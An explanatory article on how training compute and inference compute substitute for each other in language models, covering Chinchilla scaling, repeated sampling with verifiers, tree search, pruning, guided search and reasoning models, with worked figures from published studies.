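# How training compute and inference compute trade off, and what this means for synthetic data

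## Training compute, inference compute and training data

Training compute is the computation used to train a language model, and inference compute is the computation used to run it. To a degree, one can replace the other. A developer who uses more training compute can get the same quality from a smaller model, which takes less compute to run. A developer who uses less training compute can sometimes make up the difference by running the model for longer on each question. Both options also depend on how much text is available for training, and the supply of human-written text is limited. Developers therefore also train on synthetic data, which is text generated by a model, and generating it uses inference compute.

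Training compute and inference compute are both measured in FLOPs. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training a large model takes more than 10²³ FLOPs.

### Parameters, tokens and loss

A language model is a very large formula that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Software cuts text into pieces called tokens, which are short words, parts of longer words and punctuation marks. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted 16.2 billion words and 22.9 billion tokens in one collection of web pages, or about 1.4 tokens per word. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers in its formula. By convention, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text.

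During training, the model receives a stretch of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. Performance is measured by the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, averaged over many tokens, so a lower loss is better. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5% for the correct token, and a loss of 1.9 to about 15%. Models with only slightly different losses can have quite different abilities.

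After training ends, the parameters stay fixed, and any further use of the model is inference. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next token.

### The two cost rules

Running a model with N parameters on one token takes about 2N FLOP. Nearly all the computation is matrix multiplication, in which each parameter is multiplied by one incoming number and the product is added to a running sum, making two operations per parameter.

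Training takes about 6N FLOP per token, or 6ND for the whole run. The forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, uses 2N of the FLOP per token. The backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, uses about twice as much. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, explains that the backward pass does two computations at every layer. One finds how the loss responds to the layer's parameters, and the other finds how the loss responds to the layer's inputs, which is used in the preceding layer's calculation. Across all layers, each computation takes roughly 2N FLOP per token.

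Both rules come from Kaplan and colleagues, who deliberately left out the compute that depends on text length. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to relate each token to the ones before it, and this takes more compute per token as the text gets longer. Averaged over a text, the extra compute per token is about 2 × layers × text length × width, where width is the number of values the model carries for each token. For a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 8,192, this adds about 2% to the 2N when the text is 2,000 tokens long. At around 107,000 tokens it equals the 2N, so the 2N rule is a poor guide to the compute needed to answer questions about a whole book or a large body of code.

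The 6ND approximation is good for training on short texts. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared it with a full count of operations for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the ratio lay between 0.99 and 1.10. Many recent systems are mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only part of the network. For these models, N in both rules must count only the parameters that a token uses.

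### The Chinchilla law

With a fixed training budget, a developer who doubles the size of the model must halve the text, because the product ND cannot change. Hoffmann and colleagues, at the AI company DeepMind, set out to find the best division. They trained more than 400 models, ranging from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the final loss L with a formula that now carries the name of the model they built to test it, Chinchilla:

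L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and unlimited training text, because what people write is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the loss added by having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on only D tokens. A, B, α and β are fitted constants.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best ratio of tokens to parameters in three ways. Two gave about 20, but the formula above, with their published constants, implied about 70. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and found that the fitting software had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed, and that rounding had added to the error. Their corrected fit is E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366, with which the formula gives about 20 tokens per parameter. These values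 are specific to one kind of model and one body of text. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, fitted the same formula to 47 models of their own and obtained exponents of 0.18 and 0.24.

The ratio has held up better than the constants. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that the original parameter counts were ambiguous by as much as 15%. They refitted the law under three interpretations of those counts and got roughly 20 tokens per parameter each time.

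DeepMind trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Its predecessor, Gopher, used about as much training compute but split it differently between parameters and tokens. The table compares the two models using the two compute rules and the corrected constants. The last row gives their measured scores on MMLU, a test of exam questions in 57 subjects.

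| | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 70 billion | 280 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 1.4 trillion | 300 billion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Inference compute per token (2N) | 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP | 5.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.081 | 0.050 |
| Penalty for limited text | 0.075 | 0.132 |
| Loss under the law | 1.97 | 2.00 |
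| MMLU score | 67.6% | 60.0% |

Gopher's extra parameters reduce the first penalty by 0.03, but its shortage of text increases the second by almost twice that. Chinchilla is very near the optimum. Adding 1% more parameters or 1% more tokens would lower its loss by about the same amount, 0.0003, so moving compute from one to the other would gain nothing. Chinchilla also had a better training algorithm, which may explain part of its higher test score, but it is hard to attribute a lead of more than seven points over a model four times its size to that alone.

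Because α and β are nearly equal, the best N and D each grow roughly with the square root of training compute, so a hundred times the compute calls for ten times the parameters and ten times the text. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier concluded that most of any increase in compute should go into parameters, with only 1.8 times the text for ten times the compute, which would mean that text hardly ever ran short. Large models need much more text under the Chinchilla law. Hoffmann and colleagues projected 21 trillion tokens for a model with one trillion parameters and 216 trillion for one with ten trillion.

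*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the 20-to-1 rule only minimises loss for a fixed training budget. It does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards, so developers who expect many users deliberately train on well over 20 tokens per parameter, a practice called overtraining.

### Three meanings of inference cost

"Inference cost" can refer to a single token, a single answer or a model's entire period of use. These three quantities differ by many orders of magnitude, and different decisions affect each one.

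Inference takes 2N FLOP per token, where N is the model's parameter count, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP for a model of Chinchilla's size. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) observed in *Trading off compute in training and inference* that inference compute per token tends to be near the square root of training compute. The 20-to-1 rule explains why, because if the number of training tokens, D, is 20N, training takes 120N² FLOP, so N and inference compute per token both rise with the square root of training compute.

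The compute needed for an answer is the compute per token times the number of tokens read and written. Sardana and colleagues used averages from real conversations, 70 tokens in the question and 215 in the reply. An answer of that length takes about 4 × 10¹³ FLOP. A model with the same number of parameters that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it replies uses about 35 times as much.

A model's lifetime compute also depends on how much people use it. Sardana and colleagues calculate it as 6N × training tokens + 2N × served tokens, where N is the number of parameters and served tokens are all those that users ever send and receive. Training and inference compute are equal when the model has served three times as many tokens as it was trained on. This holds for a model of any size because N cancels out. For Chinchilla, which was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the two are equal at 4.2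 trillion served tokens, or nearly 15 billion of the average conversations just described.

A popular product could reach 4.2 trillion tokens in two weeks. Villalobos and Atkinson imagine 300 million users who each send one query a day, at 1,000 tokens per query.

| Model with 70 billion parameters | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 1 | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| One average answer | 285 | 4.0 × 10¹³ |
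| Training | 1.4 × 10¹² | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| One year with 300 million daily users | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |

FLOP counts understate the monetary cost of inference. According to Sardana and colleagues, chips typically reach 40–60% of their theoretical speed in training but can drop to about 1% when generating text, because tokens must be generated one at a time. If chips ran at 50% for training and for reading prompts, and at 1% for generating replies, and chip time had the same price throughout, serving Chinchilla would cost as much as training it after only about 110 billion tokens. The 1% figure is a low extreme associated with small batches, and serving many users at once raises it. Low-precision arithmetic, which many operators use for inference, also lowers the cost.

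### Several attempts at one question

An operator can also use more compute per answer through repeated sampling, which means drawing several answers to the same question and keeping one or more. The answers differ because the software normally picks each token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities.

Suppose that a single answer is correct with probability p. It is wrong with probability 1 − p, and k independent answers are all wrong with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one is correct, known as pass@k, is therefore

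pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested OpenAI's early programming model Codex on 164 short programming tasks, and they print three as examples, with p at 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The formula gives:

| p for one answer | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | ~100% | ~100% | ~100% |
| 0.17 | 17% | 84% | ~100% | ~100% |
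| 0.005 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| Average of the three | 36% | 63% | 80% | ~100% |

The formula applies to one problem at a time. Putting the average p of 0.36 into it gives 99% for ten attempts, but the true average is 63% because the hard problem lowers the average. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern on real mathematics problems. The failure rate on each problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, while the average over a whole test improves much more slowly because a few problems have a very small p. On the full set of 164 tasks, Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred.

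A correct answer among a hundred is useful only to someone who can pick it out. A verifier is a procedure that tells correct outputs from wrong ones, such as a unit test that runs a program and checks its results, a proof checker, or a second model trained to score answers. Chen and colleagues measured how much a verifier helps, using a further-trained version of Codex. The model solved 77.5% of the tasks when the researchers used unit tests to choose among 100 programs, and 44.5% when they instead chose the program with the highest average log-probability per token.

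### When text runs short

Synthetic data is training data that a model has produced by restating existing documents, answering questions or writing something new. Generating each token uses inference compute, and training a model on it then uses training compute.

A data bottleneck occurs when the supply of useful fresh text, rather than compute, limits further gains from training. Under the Chinchilla law, if the training text is fixed at 1.4 trillion tokens and the model grows without limit, the penalty for limited size approaches zero but the penalty for limited text stays at 0.075, so the loss never falls below 1.89. A developer in that position could still use compute for a larger model, further passes over the same text, more work on each answer, or generating new text with a model. The question is whether any of these can make up for the missing data, and whether the compute that does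 so is training compute or inference compute.

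## What it means for training and inference compute to substitute for each other

Training and inference compute substitute for each other when a developer can use less of one and more of the other without changing the system's performance. This is easiest to see on a chart with training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute per answer on the vertical axis. Each system is a point on the chart, and a curve of equal performance connects all the points with the same score on the same test.

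Both axes are in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, and half an OOM is a factor of about three. The exchange rate is how many OOMs of one kind of compute replace one OOM of the other along a curve. Suppose a developer cuts training compute to a tenth, and the resulting model matches the original if it uses 15 times as much compute per answer. Because 15 is about 10^1.2, the exchange rate is 1 OOM of training for 1.2 OOMs of inference.

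The rate changes along the curve, which usually looks like an L with a rounded corner. On the upright part, even a large increase in inference compute saves almost no training compute, while on the flat part, extra training compute saves almost no inference compute. The span is the stretch around the corner where adding one kind of compute still saves a meaningful amount of the other, and it has a length along each axis.

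Adding compute differs from substituting one kind for the other, because it moves a system to a better curve. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* gives an example that involves both. Model A uses 10²⁶ FLOP for training and 10²⁶ FLOP for inference. Its owner can double the output by using another 10²⁶ FLOP either for inference, to run twice as many copies, or for training. Both options add compute. Substitution is the choice between the two larger systems, which produce the same output with different mixes of training and inference compute. In this example, inference compute is the total across all copies and performance is the amount of work done, but the curves work in the same way.

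*Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) reports that letting a model look up passages and choose among several answers improved its MMLU score as much as at least 11 times the training compute would have. This saves about one order of magnitude of training compute. To calculate an exchange rate between training and inference compute, one would also have to count the extra inference compute used per question.

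### Jones's experiment with Hex

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the trade-off between training and inference compute with agents that play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones trained the agents with AlphaZero, an algorithm that combines a neural network with a tree search. The network evaluates positions, and the search uses it to explore possible continuations, running it once for each position (or node) added to the tree. More nodes therefore mean more inference compute per move. The search finds better moves than the network would alone, so the agent can learn from games against itself.

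Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from one layer of one neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them by playing them against one another, 1,024 games per pair. The ratings use the Elo scale, on which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. He set perfect play at zero. Over the range where training helped, ten times the training compute added about 500 points.

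All the agents were trained with a 64-node search. Jones took snapshots of the agents trained on the 9×9 board and tested them with searches of 1 to 512 nodes. For every tenfold increase in training compute, he could cut test-time compute by a factor of about 15 without changing the rating. That is 1 order of magnitude of training compute for 1.2 orders of magnitude of inference compute. The trade-off ended at a one-node search, the smallest an agent can run.

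The near-equal rate surprised Jones because he had expected that replacing training compute would take much more test-time compute. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's play across all the positions it might meet.

The experiment separates the effects of the two budgets unusually well because it kept the network, algorithm and game the same. But it was tiny, with a largest training budget of about 10¹⁷ FLOP, almost six million times smaller than Chinchilla's. Results from other games suggest that the span depends heavily on the task. In *AlphaDDA* (2021), an AlphaZero agent stopped improving at about 40 search simulations per move in Connect Four and about 200 in Othello.

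### Five techniques compared

Villalobos and Atkinson, writing for the research institute Epoch AI in July 2023, looked for the same kind of exchange in other systems. They repeated and extended Jones's experiment, and used published results for three other techniques. For each, they fitted a formula that predicts performance from training and inference compute, drew curves of equal performance, and measured the part of each curve where the exchange rate was better than 6 to 1. At 6 to 1, saving a further 10% of one kind of compute takes almost 90% more of the other.

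| Technique | What it changes | Tested on | Largest training span | Largest inference span | Span as performance rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More training tokens per parameter | Parameters | Language-model loss | 1.2 OOM | 0.7 OOM | Constant |
| Tree search | Network runs per move | Hex | 1.6 OOM | 1.6 OOM | Shrinks to zero near perfect play |
| Pruning | Parameters | Image classifiers | About 1 OOM | About 1 OOM | Grows slightly |
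| Repeated sampling, cheap verification | Answers per problem | Programming problems | 3 OOM | 6 OOM | Grows |
| Repeated sampling, expensive verification | Answers per problem | Programming problems | 1 OOM | 1.45 OOM | Constant |
| Chain of thought | Tokens per answer | Not estimated | – | – | Unknown |

The two span columns list maximums, which do not always come from the same case. In Hex, 1 OOM of training replaced a little more than 1.6 OOM of inference for weak agents, while 1.6 OOM of training replaced only 1.1 OOM of inference for strong ones. The table takes the larger number from each case, so it seems to show 1.6 OOM of training replacing 1.6 OOM of inference, which happened in neither. Jones's figure of 1 OOM of training for 1.2 OOM of inference lies between the two cases.

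**Tokens per parameter.** The first row follows from the Chinchilla law with its original constants. A developer who overtrains a smaller model can reduce inference compute by 0.7 OOM, a factor of five, in exchange for 1.2 OOM more training compute. The corrected constants of Besiroglu and colleagues give a similar result with the same 6-to-1 limit, about 1.0 OOM of training for 0.7 of inference. Villalobos and Atkinson's summary also describes a larger trade, in which 2 OOM of extra training saves 1 OOM of inference at Chinchilla's level of performance. This exceeds the span in their table and is impossible under the corrected constants. A model with a tenth of Chinchilla's parameters would have a penalty of 0.18 for limited size alone, while Chinchilla's two penalties total only 0.156, so the smaller model could not match Chinchilla's performance with any amount of training text.

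The 6-to-1 limit is a choice, and a developer who accepted no rate worse than 3 to 1 would have a span under the corrected law of about 0.5 OOM of training compute for 0.6 OOM of inference compute.

**Pruning** removes parameters from a trained network. In the version that Villalobos and Atkinson analysed, the developer trains a network, sets the 20% of parameters closest to zero to exactly zero, returns the others to their values from the start of training or soon after, and trains again. Ten rounds leave about a tenth of the parameters, which saves 1 OOM of inference compute. Each round takes less compute than the one before because the network is smaller, so total training compute is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on, or about 4.5 times the original. The developer therefore uses 0.65 OOM more training compute to save 1 OOM of inference compute, which is better than a one-to-one trade. The calculation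 assumes that chips skip the zeros, since a chip that still multiplies by them does as much work as before.

Rosenfeld, Frankle and colleagues collected the data for *On the Predictability of Pruning Across Scales* (2020). They pruned image classifiers of many widths and depths and recorded the error at more than 4,500 combinations of network, training set and pruning level. As they removed more parameters, the error barely changed at first, then rose steadily, and finally levelled off at a high value. A heavily pruned large network could have the same error as a lightly pruned small one, and these matching pairs make it possible to draw a curve of equal performance.

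Larger networks gave better exchange rates, but Villalobos and Atkinson suspect this is because the largest ones were too big for their training sets and had many unneeded parameters. They do not expect the same improvement with size on harder tasks or in models that generate text.

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) tested repeated sampling on competitive programming problems, using models of 300 million to 41 billion parameters and drawing up to a million programs per problem. Each tenfold increase in samples raised the solve rate by a roughly constant amount, and by more for larger models. A small model therefore needs many more samples to match a large one.

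The two rows for repeated sampling reflect two ways of scoring. When verification takes little effort, the system may submit every program, so the score is pass@k. The fitted exchange was 2 orders of magnitude (OOM) of training compute for 3 to 4 OOM of inference compute at low solve rates, and 4 OOM for 6 OOM near perfect accuracy. When verification takes a lot of effort, the system may submit only ten programs. More sampling eventually stopped helping in this case, so the fitted exchange was 1 OOM of training compute for 1.45 OOM of inference compute.

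Even in the expensive case, AlphaCode had a rough check. Every problem came with example tests, which eliminated more than 99% of the programs before the system chose its ten. Without any filter, generating more programs did not raise the solve rate, because ten programs picked at random from a million are no better than the first ten. On a task with no rough check, a developer should expect a less favorable rate than the table's 1 for 1.45.

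The 6 OOM figure is the least well supported number in the table. Villalobos and Atkinson obtained it by extending their formula over twice the range of the data, and they say they have low confidence in it. They also tried Minerva, a Google model for mathematics, and its accuracy levelled off even when a problem counted as solved if any sampled answer was correct. If AlphaCode's results would also level off with enough samples, the formula for cases where verification takes little compute is wrong.

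*Code Generation with AlphaCodium* (2024) quotes AlphaCode 2's developers as reporting that it needs about 100 samples to match what AlphaCode did with a million, a saving of 4 OOM. This doesn't give an exchange rate between training and inference compute, because AlphaCode 2 had a newer base model and extensive extra training on contest problems, so the comparison mixes the effects of more training compute and better methods.

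### Why the span stays constant, shrinks or grows

Villalobos and Atkinson found three shapes of trade-off, which differ in what happens to the span as performance improves.

Overtraining offers the same range of tradeoffs for large and small models. Under the Chinchilla law, the exchange rate between training and inference compute depends only on the ratio between the penalty for limited size and the penalty for limited text. A better model has smaller penalties, but multiplying its parameters and tokens by the same factors as a weaker model's changes the ratio in the same way. Making a model five times smaller therefore requires the same factor of extra training compute whether the model is large or small. This holds as long as performance is far from any ceiling.

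In Hex, the range over which training and tree search can substitute for each other shrinks as an agent approaches perfect play, because its rating can go no higher. In the fitted formula, training and search each add rating points along an S-curve that flattens out at a maximum. Suppose, for illustration, that training can add at most 1,000 points and search at most 500. An agent that needs 700 points can get anywhere from 0 to 500 of them from search. An agent that needs 1,400 must get at least 900 from training and at least 400 from search, so only 100 points can shift between them. At 1,500, both must be at their maximum. In the real data, larger networks alone got agents no closer than about 500 Elo points to perfect play, and the rest had to come from search.

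For repeated sampling with verification that takes little compute, the span grows as the solve rate rises, at least in the fitted formula. In that formula, the solve rate is roughly the logarithm of training compute multiplied by the logarithm of the number of samples, each measured from some starting point. A curve of equal performance is therefore a hyperbola in the two logarithms, like xy = 4 or xy = 9. At a higher solve rate, the hyperbola lies farther from the origin and bends more gradually, so more of it falls within the 6-to-1 limit. This holds only if the solve rate never levels off, which is doubtful given the Minerva results.

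The classification of sampling with expensive verification is uncertain. Villalobos and Atkinson list its span as constant in their table, but use the technique as an example of a shrinking span when they discuss the three shapes. The AlphaCode data cover too few orders of magnitude to show which is correct.

### Combining techniques

The inference compute for an answer is roughly 2 × parameters × tokens × attempts. Techniques that act on different factors can multiply each other's effects, so their spans in orders of magnitude add up. Villalobos and Atkinson checked this in Hex by varying both network size and the number of search nodes, and the combined span was close to the sum of the separate ones.

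Villalobos and Atkinson expect much less from combining techniques that act on the same factor. Overtraining and pruning both reduce the number of parameters. A small model trained on so much text that it uses nearly all its capacity has few parameters that pruning could remove without harm. Tree search and repeated sampling both run the network more times on one problem, and further samples don't help if a longer search has already solved it. For tasks where solutions aren't easy to verify, they put the realistic limit for combinations at 2 to 3 OOM.

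Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, studied two techniques that act on different factors: overtraining a small model and drawing repeated samples from it. They fitted one formula for parameters, training tokens and number of samples to 106 models, and compared models at equal inference compute, so that a model half the size could draw twice as many samples. The best models were much smaller than Chinchilla's rule recommends and were trained on far more text per parameter. The models all had fewer than a billion parameters and the tests were simple, so the results support combining the two techniques more than they support any particular exchange rate between training and inference compute for large models.

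### Measurements on reasoning models

Villalobos and Atkinson's estimates predate reasoning models, which developers train to write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. The pair left out chain of thought because they found little data on it and, in 2023, users could mostly just turn it on or off. Some reasoning models now have low, medium and high effort settings, so researchers can vary inference compute in increments.

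*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates the exchange rate for recent models from public test results. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens for the whole test, and models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. The paper reports this as 1 OOM of training for 1.4 OOM of inference, in line with the 2023 estimates, but the token counts differ by a factor of only about 14, which is 1.2 OOM.

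The ratio of tokens also differs from the ratio of inference compute, because a model with less training compute is usually smaller and uses less compute per token. If compute per token scales with the square root of training compute, the smaller models used about 4.5 times as much inference compute, or 0.7 OOM. Both ratios are rough, because the comparison groups models from different developers and dates, and outsiders estimated the training compute of most of the closed models.

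The rate also varies from test to test. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, one with nine times the training compute of the other. The larger model gained about five times as much from extra tokens on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench. He suggests that extra tokens help small models more on easy tasks and large models more on hard ones.

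The accuracy of reasoning models also levels off as inference compute increases. In *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, a 2025 comparison of 19 models, this happened below 10¹⁶ FLOP on two easier mathematics tests and took much more compute on harder ones. Longer answers can also be a poor use of compute. In *Scale or Reason?* (2025), models that had learned to reason from another model's outputs wrote answers 7 to 15 times as long as those of ordinary models of the same size. The reasoning models came close to the best accuracy for a given amount of inference compute on open-ended questions, but fell well behind on multiple-choice ones.

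The trade-off also depends on the kind of training. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. *How well does RL scale* estimates, based on OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5, that ten times as much compute in this stage was worth only about three times as many tokens per answer, or 1 OOM of training for 0.5 OOM of inference. That is less than half of what Jones found, and the estimate relies on a handful of published charts.

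Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* summarises Jones's and the 2023 results the other way round, with 1 OOM of inference often worth 0.5 to 1 OOM of pre-training, the main stage of training on text. That is a reasonable range for tasks where both kinds of compute still help, but it describes movement along a fixed curve, and the curve shifts as methods improve. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that the price of reaching a given level of performance through inference falls quickly, so a developer who cannot afford to replace training with inference one year may be able to the next.

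## Spending more computation on each answer

A trained model's parameters are fixed, so extra inference compute can improve its answers only by changing what the model writes or which answers the system keeps. The system can generate many independent answers and select one, or use a scoring model to guide the writing step by step. A developer can also train the model to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

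### Many samples and a way to choose

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 independent answers per problem and measured the share of problems with at least one correct answer. They call this share coverage, and it equals pass@k averaged over a test. They used two sets of math word problems (grade-school GSM8K and the harder MATH), formal statements to prove in the proof checker Lean, competitive programming problems from CodeContests, and SWE-bench Lite, which asks for fixes to real software bugs. On SWE-bench Lite they stopped at 250 attempts per problem to limit the cost.

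| Model | Task | Coverage with few samples | Coverage with many samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% (1) | 56% (250) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MATH | 82.9% (100) | 98.4% (10,000) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% (1) | 57% (10,000) |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% (1) | 7.1% (10,000) |
| All eight Pythia models | CodeContests | 0% (1) | 0% (10,000) |

With 250 attempts, a much weaker model beat the best single-attempt system on SWE-bench Lite at the time, which solved 43% of the problems. For most models and tasks, coverage c followed a curve of the form c ≈ exp(a·k^b), where k is the number of attempts and a and b are fitted constants, both negative. A curve of this form through the two SWE-bench figures reaches about 32% at 10 attempts and 50% at 100, so over this range each tenfold increase in attempts raises coverage by a similar amount.

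The 57% for Pythia-160M, a tiny model, may be partly due to luck, because MATH is graded only on the final answer and many of the answers are small whole numbers that a model can guess. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning that had led to correct answers and found 96 of them valid. But those chains came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct working on the easier GSM8K problems, so they are weak evidence about a model fifty times smaller.

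Picking the correct answer was harder for the word problems, which have no automatic checker. The researchers tried taking the most common answer, taking the answer that a scoring model rated highest, and holding a vote weighted by those ratings. All three methods levelled off at around 100 samples. Between 100 and 10,000 samples on MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose by more than 15 points, while the biggest improvement from any selection method was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

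Voting stops improving with more samples because they only measure more exactly which answer the model gives most often. Suppose a model gives the right answer to some problem 5% of the time and a particular wrong answer 20% of the time. With ten samples, the right answer might win by chance. With 10,000, it will get about 500 votes against 2,000 and almost certainly lose. A scoring model could in principle pick out the rare correct answer, but more samples also give it more chances to overrate a wrong one.

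Programs and formal proofs avoid most of this difficulty because software can check each attempt, but the checks can be faulty. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code. For 35 of the 122 CodeContests problems with Python solutions, the tests rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct.

Whether sampling a small model many times is worthwhile also depends on the task. At equal inference compute, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter version on GSM8K, MATH and the Lean problems, but the larger model was almost always the better choice on CodeContests. On SWE-bench Lite, five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the faults for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51. A fault counts as fixed in the DeepSeek result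 if any of the five attempts passes the tests, so only someone who already has good tests can get this saving.

### Search guided by a scoring model

Independent sampling wastes compute by finishing solutions that went wrong in their first line. A model that scores partial solutions lets the system abandon these early. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 500 MATH questions with a version of Google's PaLM 2, using selection methods that had no access to the correct answers.

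Their scorer, called a process reward model, estimates after each step how likely the solution is to end correctly. To train it, they had the language model finish partial solutions many times and recorded how often the result was right. Their main search method is beam search. With a budget of 16 and a beam width of 4, the model writes 16 versions of the first step, the system keeps the four that score best, and the model continues each in four ways, making 16 again. This repeats until the solutions are complete or 40 rounds have passed. The system then adds up the scores of solutions that share a final answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

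With small budgets, beam search clearly beat independent sampling with the same scorer, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew toward 256 solutions, and it often did worse. Snell and colleagues sorted the questions into five levels by how often the model got them right. More beam search lowered accuracy on the two easiest levels. On the third and fourth it helped consistently, and on the hardest level no method made much progress.

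The losses probably occur because a stronger search also turns up more bad solutions that the scorer rates too highly. Some of the winning solutions ended in repetitive steps with no content, and others had only one or two steps. The most thorough method, which simulated several steps ahead before scoring, generally did worst for the compute it used. On easy questions the scorer is mostly right to begin with, so extra search mostly turns up its errors.

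They also trained a version of the model to revise its earlier attempts, using examples in which up to four wrong answers came before a right one. Its accuracy rose with each revision, even past the four it had seen in training, but the next revision turned about 38% of correct answers into wrong ones. The system therefore had to choose among all the attempts instead of keeping the last. The model did best on easy questions when it spent the whole budget on successive revisions, and on harder ones when it also made some new attempts from scratch.

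Choosing the method by question difficulty gave about the same accuracy as ordinary sampling with as little as a quarter of the compute. That figure excludes the compute used to judge difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per question, or eight times the largest search budget. A practical system would need to judge difficulty with much less compute.

#### Against a model 14 times larger

Snell and colleagues then asked whether a developer should use extra compute for a larger model or for more inference with the small one. A model with M times the parameters takes M times the compute both to train and to run. If the developer trains the small model instead, the compute saved in training can also go to inference. By the usual estimates of training and inference compute, the small model can then use M + 3(M − 1)/R times its normal inference compute, where R is the number of tokens generated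 over the model's lifetime divided by the number of training tokens. With M = 14, the three cases they studied work out as follows.

| R (lifetime inference tokens ÷ training tokens) | Inference compute for the small model, relative to normal |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | About 258 times |
| 0.79 | About 63 times |
| 22 | About 16 times |

With the same total compute as the larger model, the small model can therefore make hundreds of attempts per question if it is lightly used, but only about 16 if it is heavily used. In the results, the small model with extra inference generally did better on easy and medium questions under light use. The larger model was usually better on hard questions. It was also usually better under heavy use, where the small model kept an advantage mainly on easy questions.

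The comparison favored the small model in several ways. The larger model gave a single answer with no extra inference compute, and it was trained on the same amount of text, so all its extra training compute went into parameters. The small model's method also relied on difficulty levels that the researchers had worked out from the correct answers. The larger model still won on the hard questions, so that part of the result is more reliable than the rest.

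Later work reported small models beating larger ones across much wider gaps in size. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter model using search outperformed a 405-billion-parameter model on a 500-question MATH test, and a 7-billion-parameter model outperformed the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on that test and on a harder competition. The best search method depended on the model, the scorer and the difficulty of the problem, so the search must be tuned for each combination to get these results. The results also all come from mathematics, where models that score individual steps work unusually well.

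### Long reasoning

Reasoning models do much of their searching within a single answer. Unlike independent samples, each step in an answer can build on everything before it. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's parameters to make text that led to correct results more likely. Breaking a problem into parts, noticing an error and starting again all raise the chance of a correct result, so the model learns to do them more often and its answers grow longer.

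The reinforcement learning stage takes training compute, and it mainly helps the model use inference compute. In an example from *How well does RL scale*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, this training improved accuracy somewhat at a fixed answer length. It also let the model make good use of reasoning chains about 30 times longer, which contributed much more to the improvement. Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate that, on three science and mathematics tests, an ordinary model would need ten times the training compute to match a reasoning model of similar scale.

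Accuracy typically rises with the logarithm of the number of tokens. Another essay by Ord, *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, points out that a straight line on the usual log-scale charts means each equal gain takes exponentially more tokens. If using ten times as many tokens adds 15 points, adding another 15 takes a hundred times the original number.

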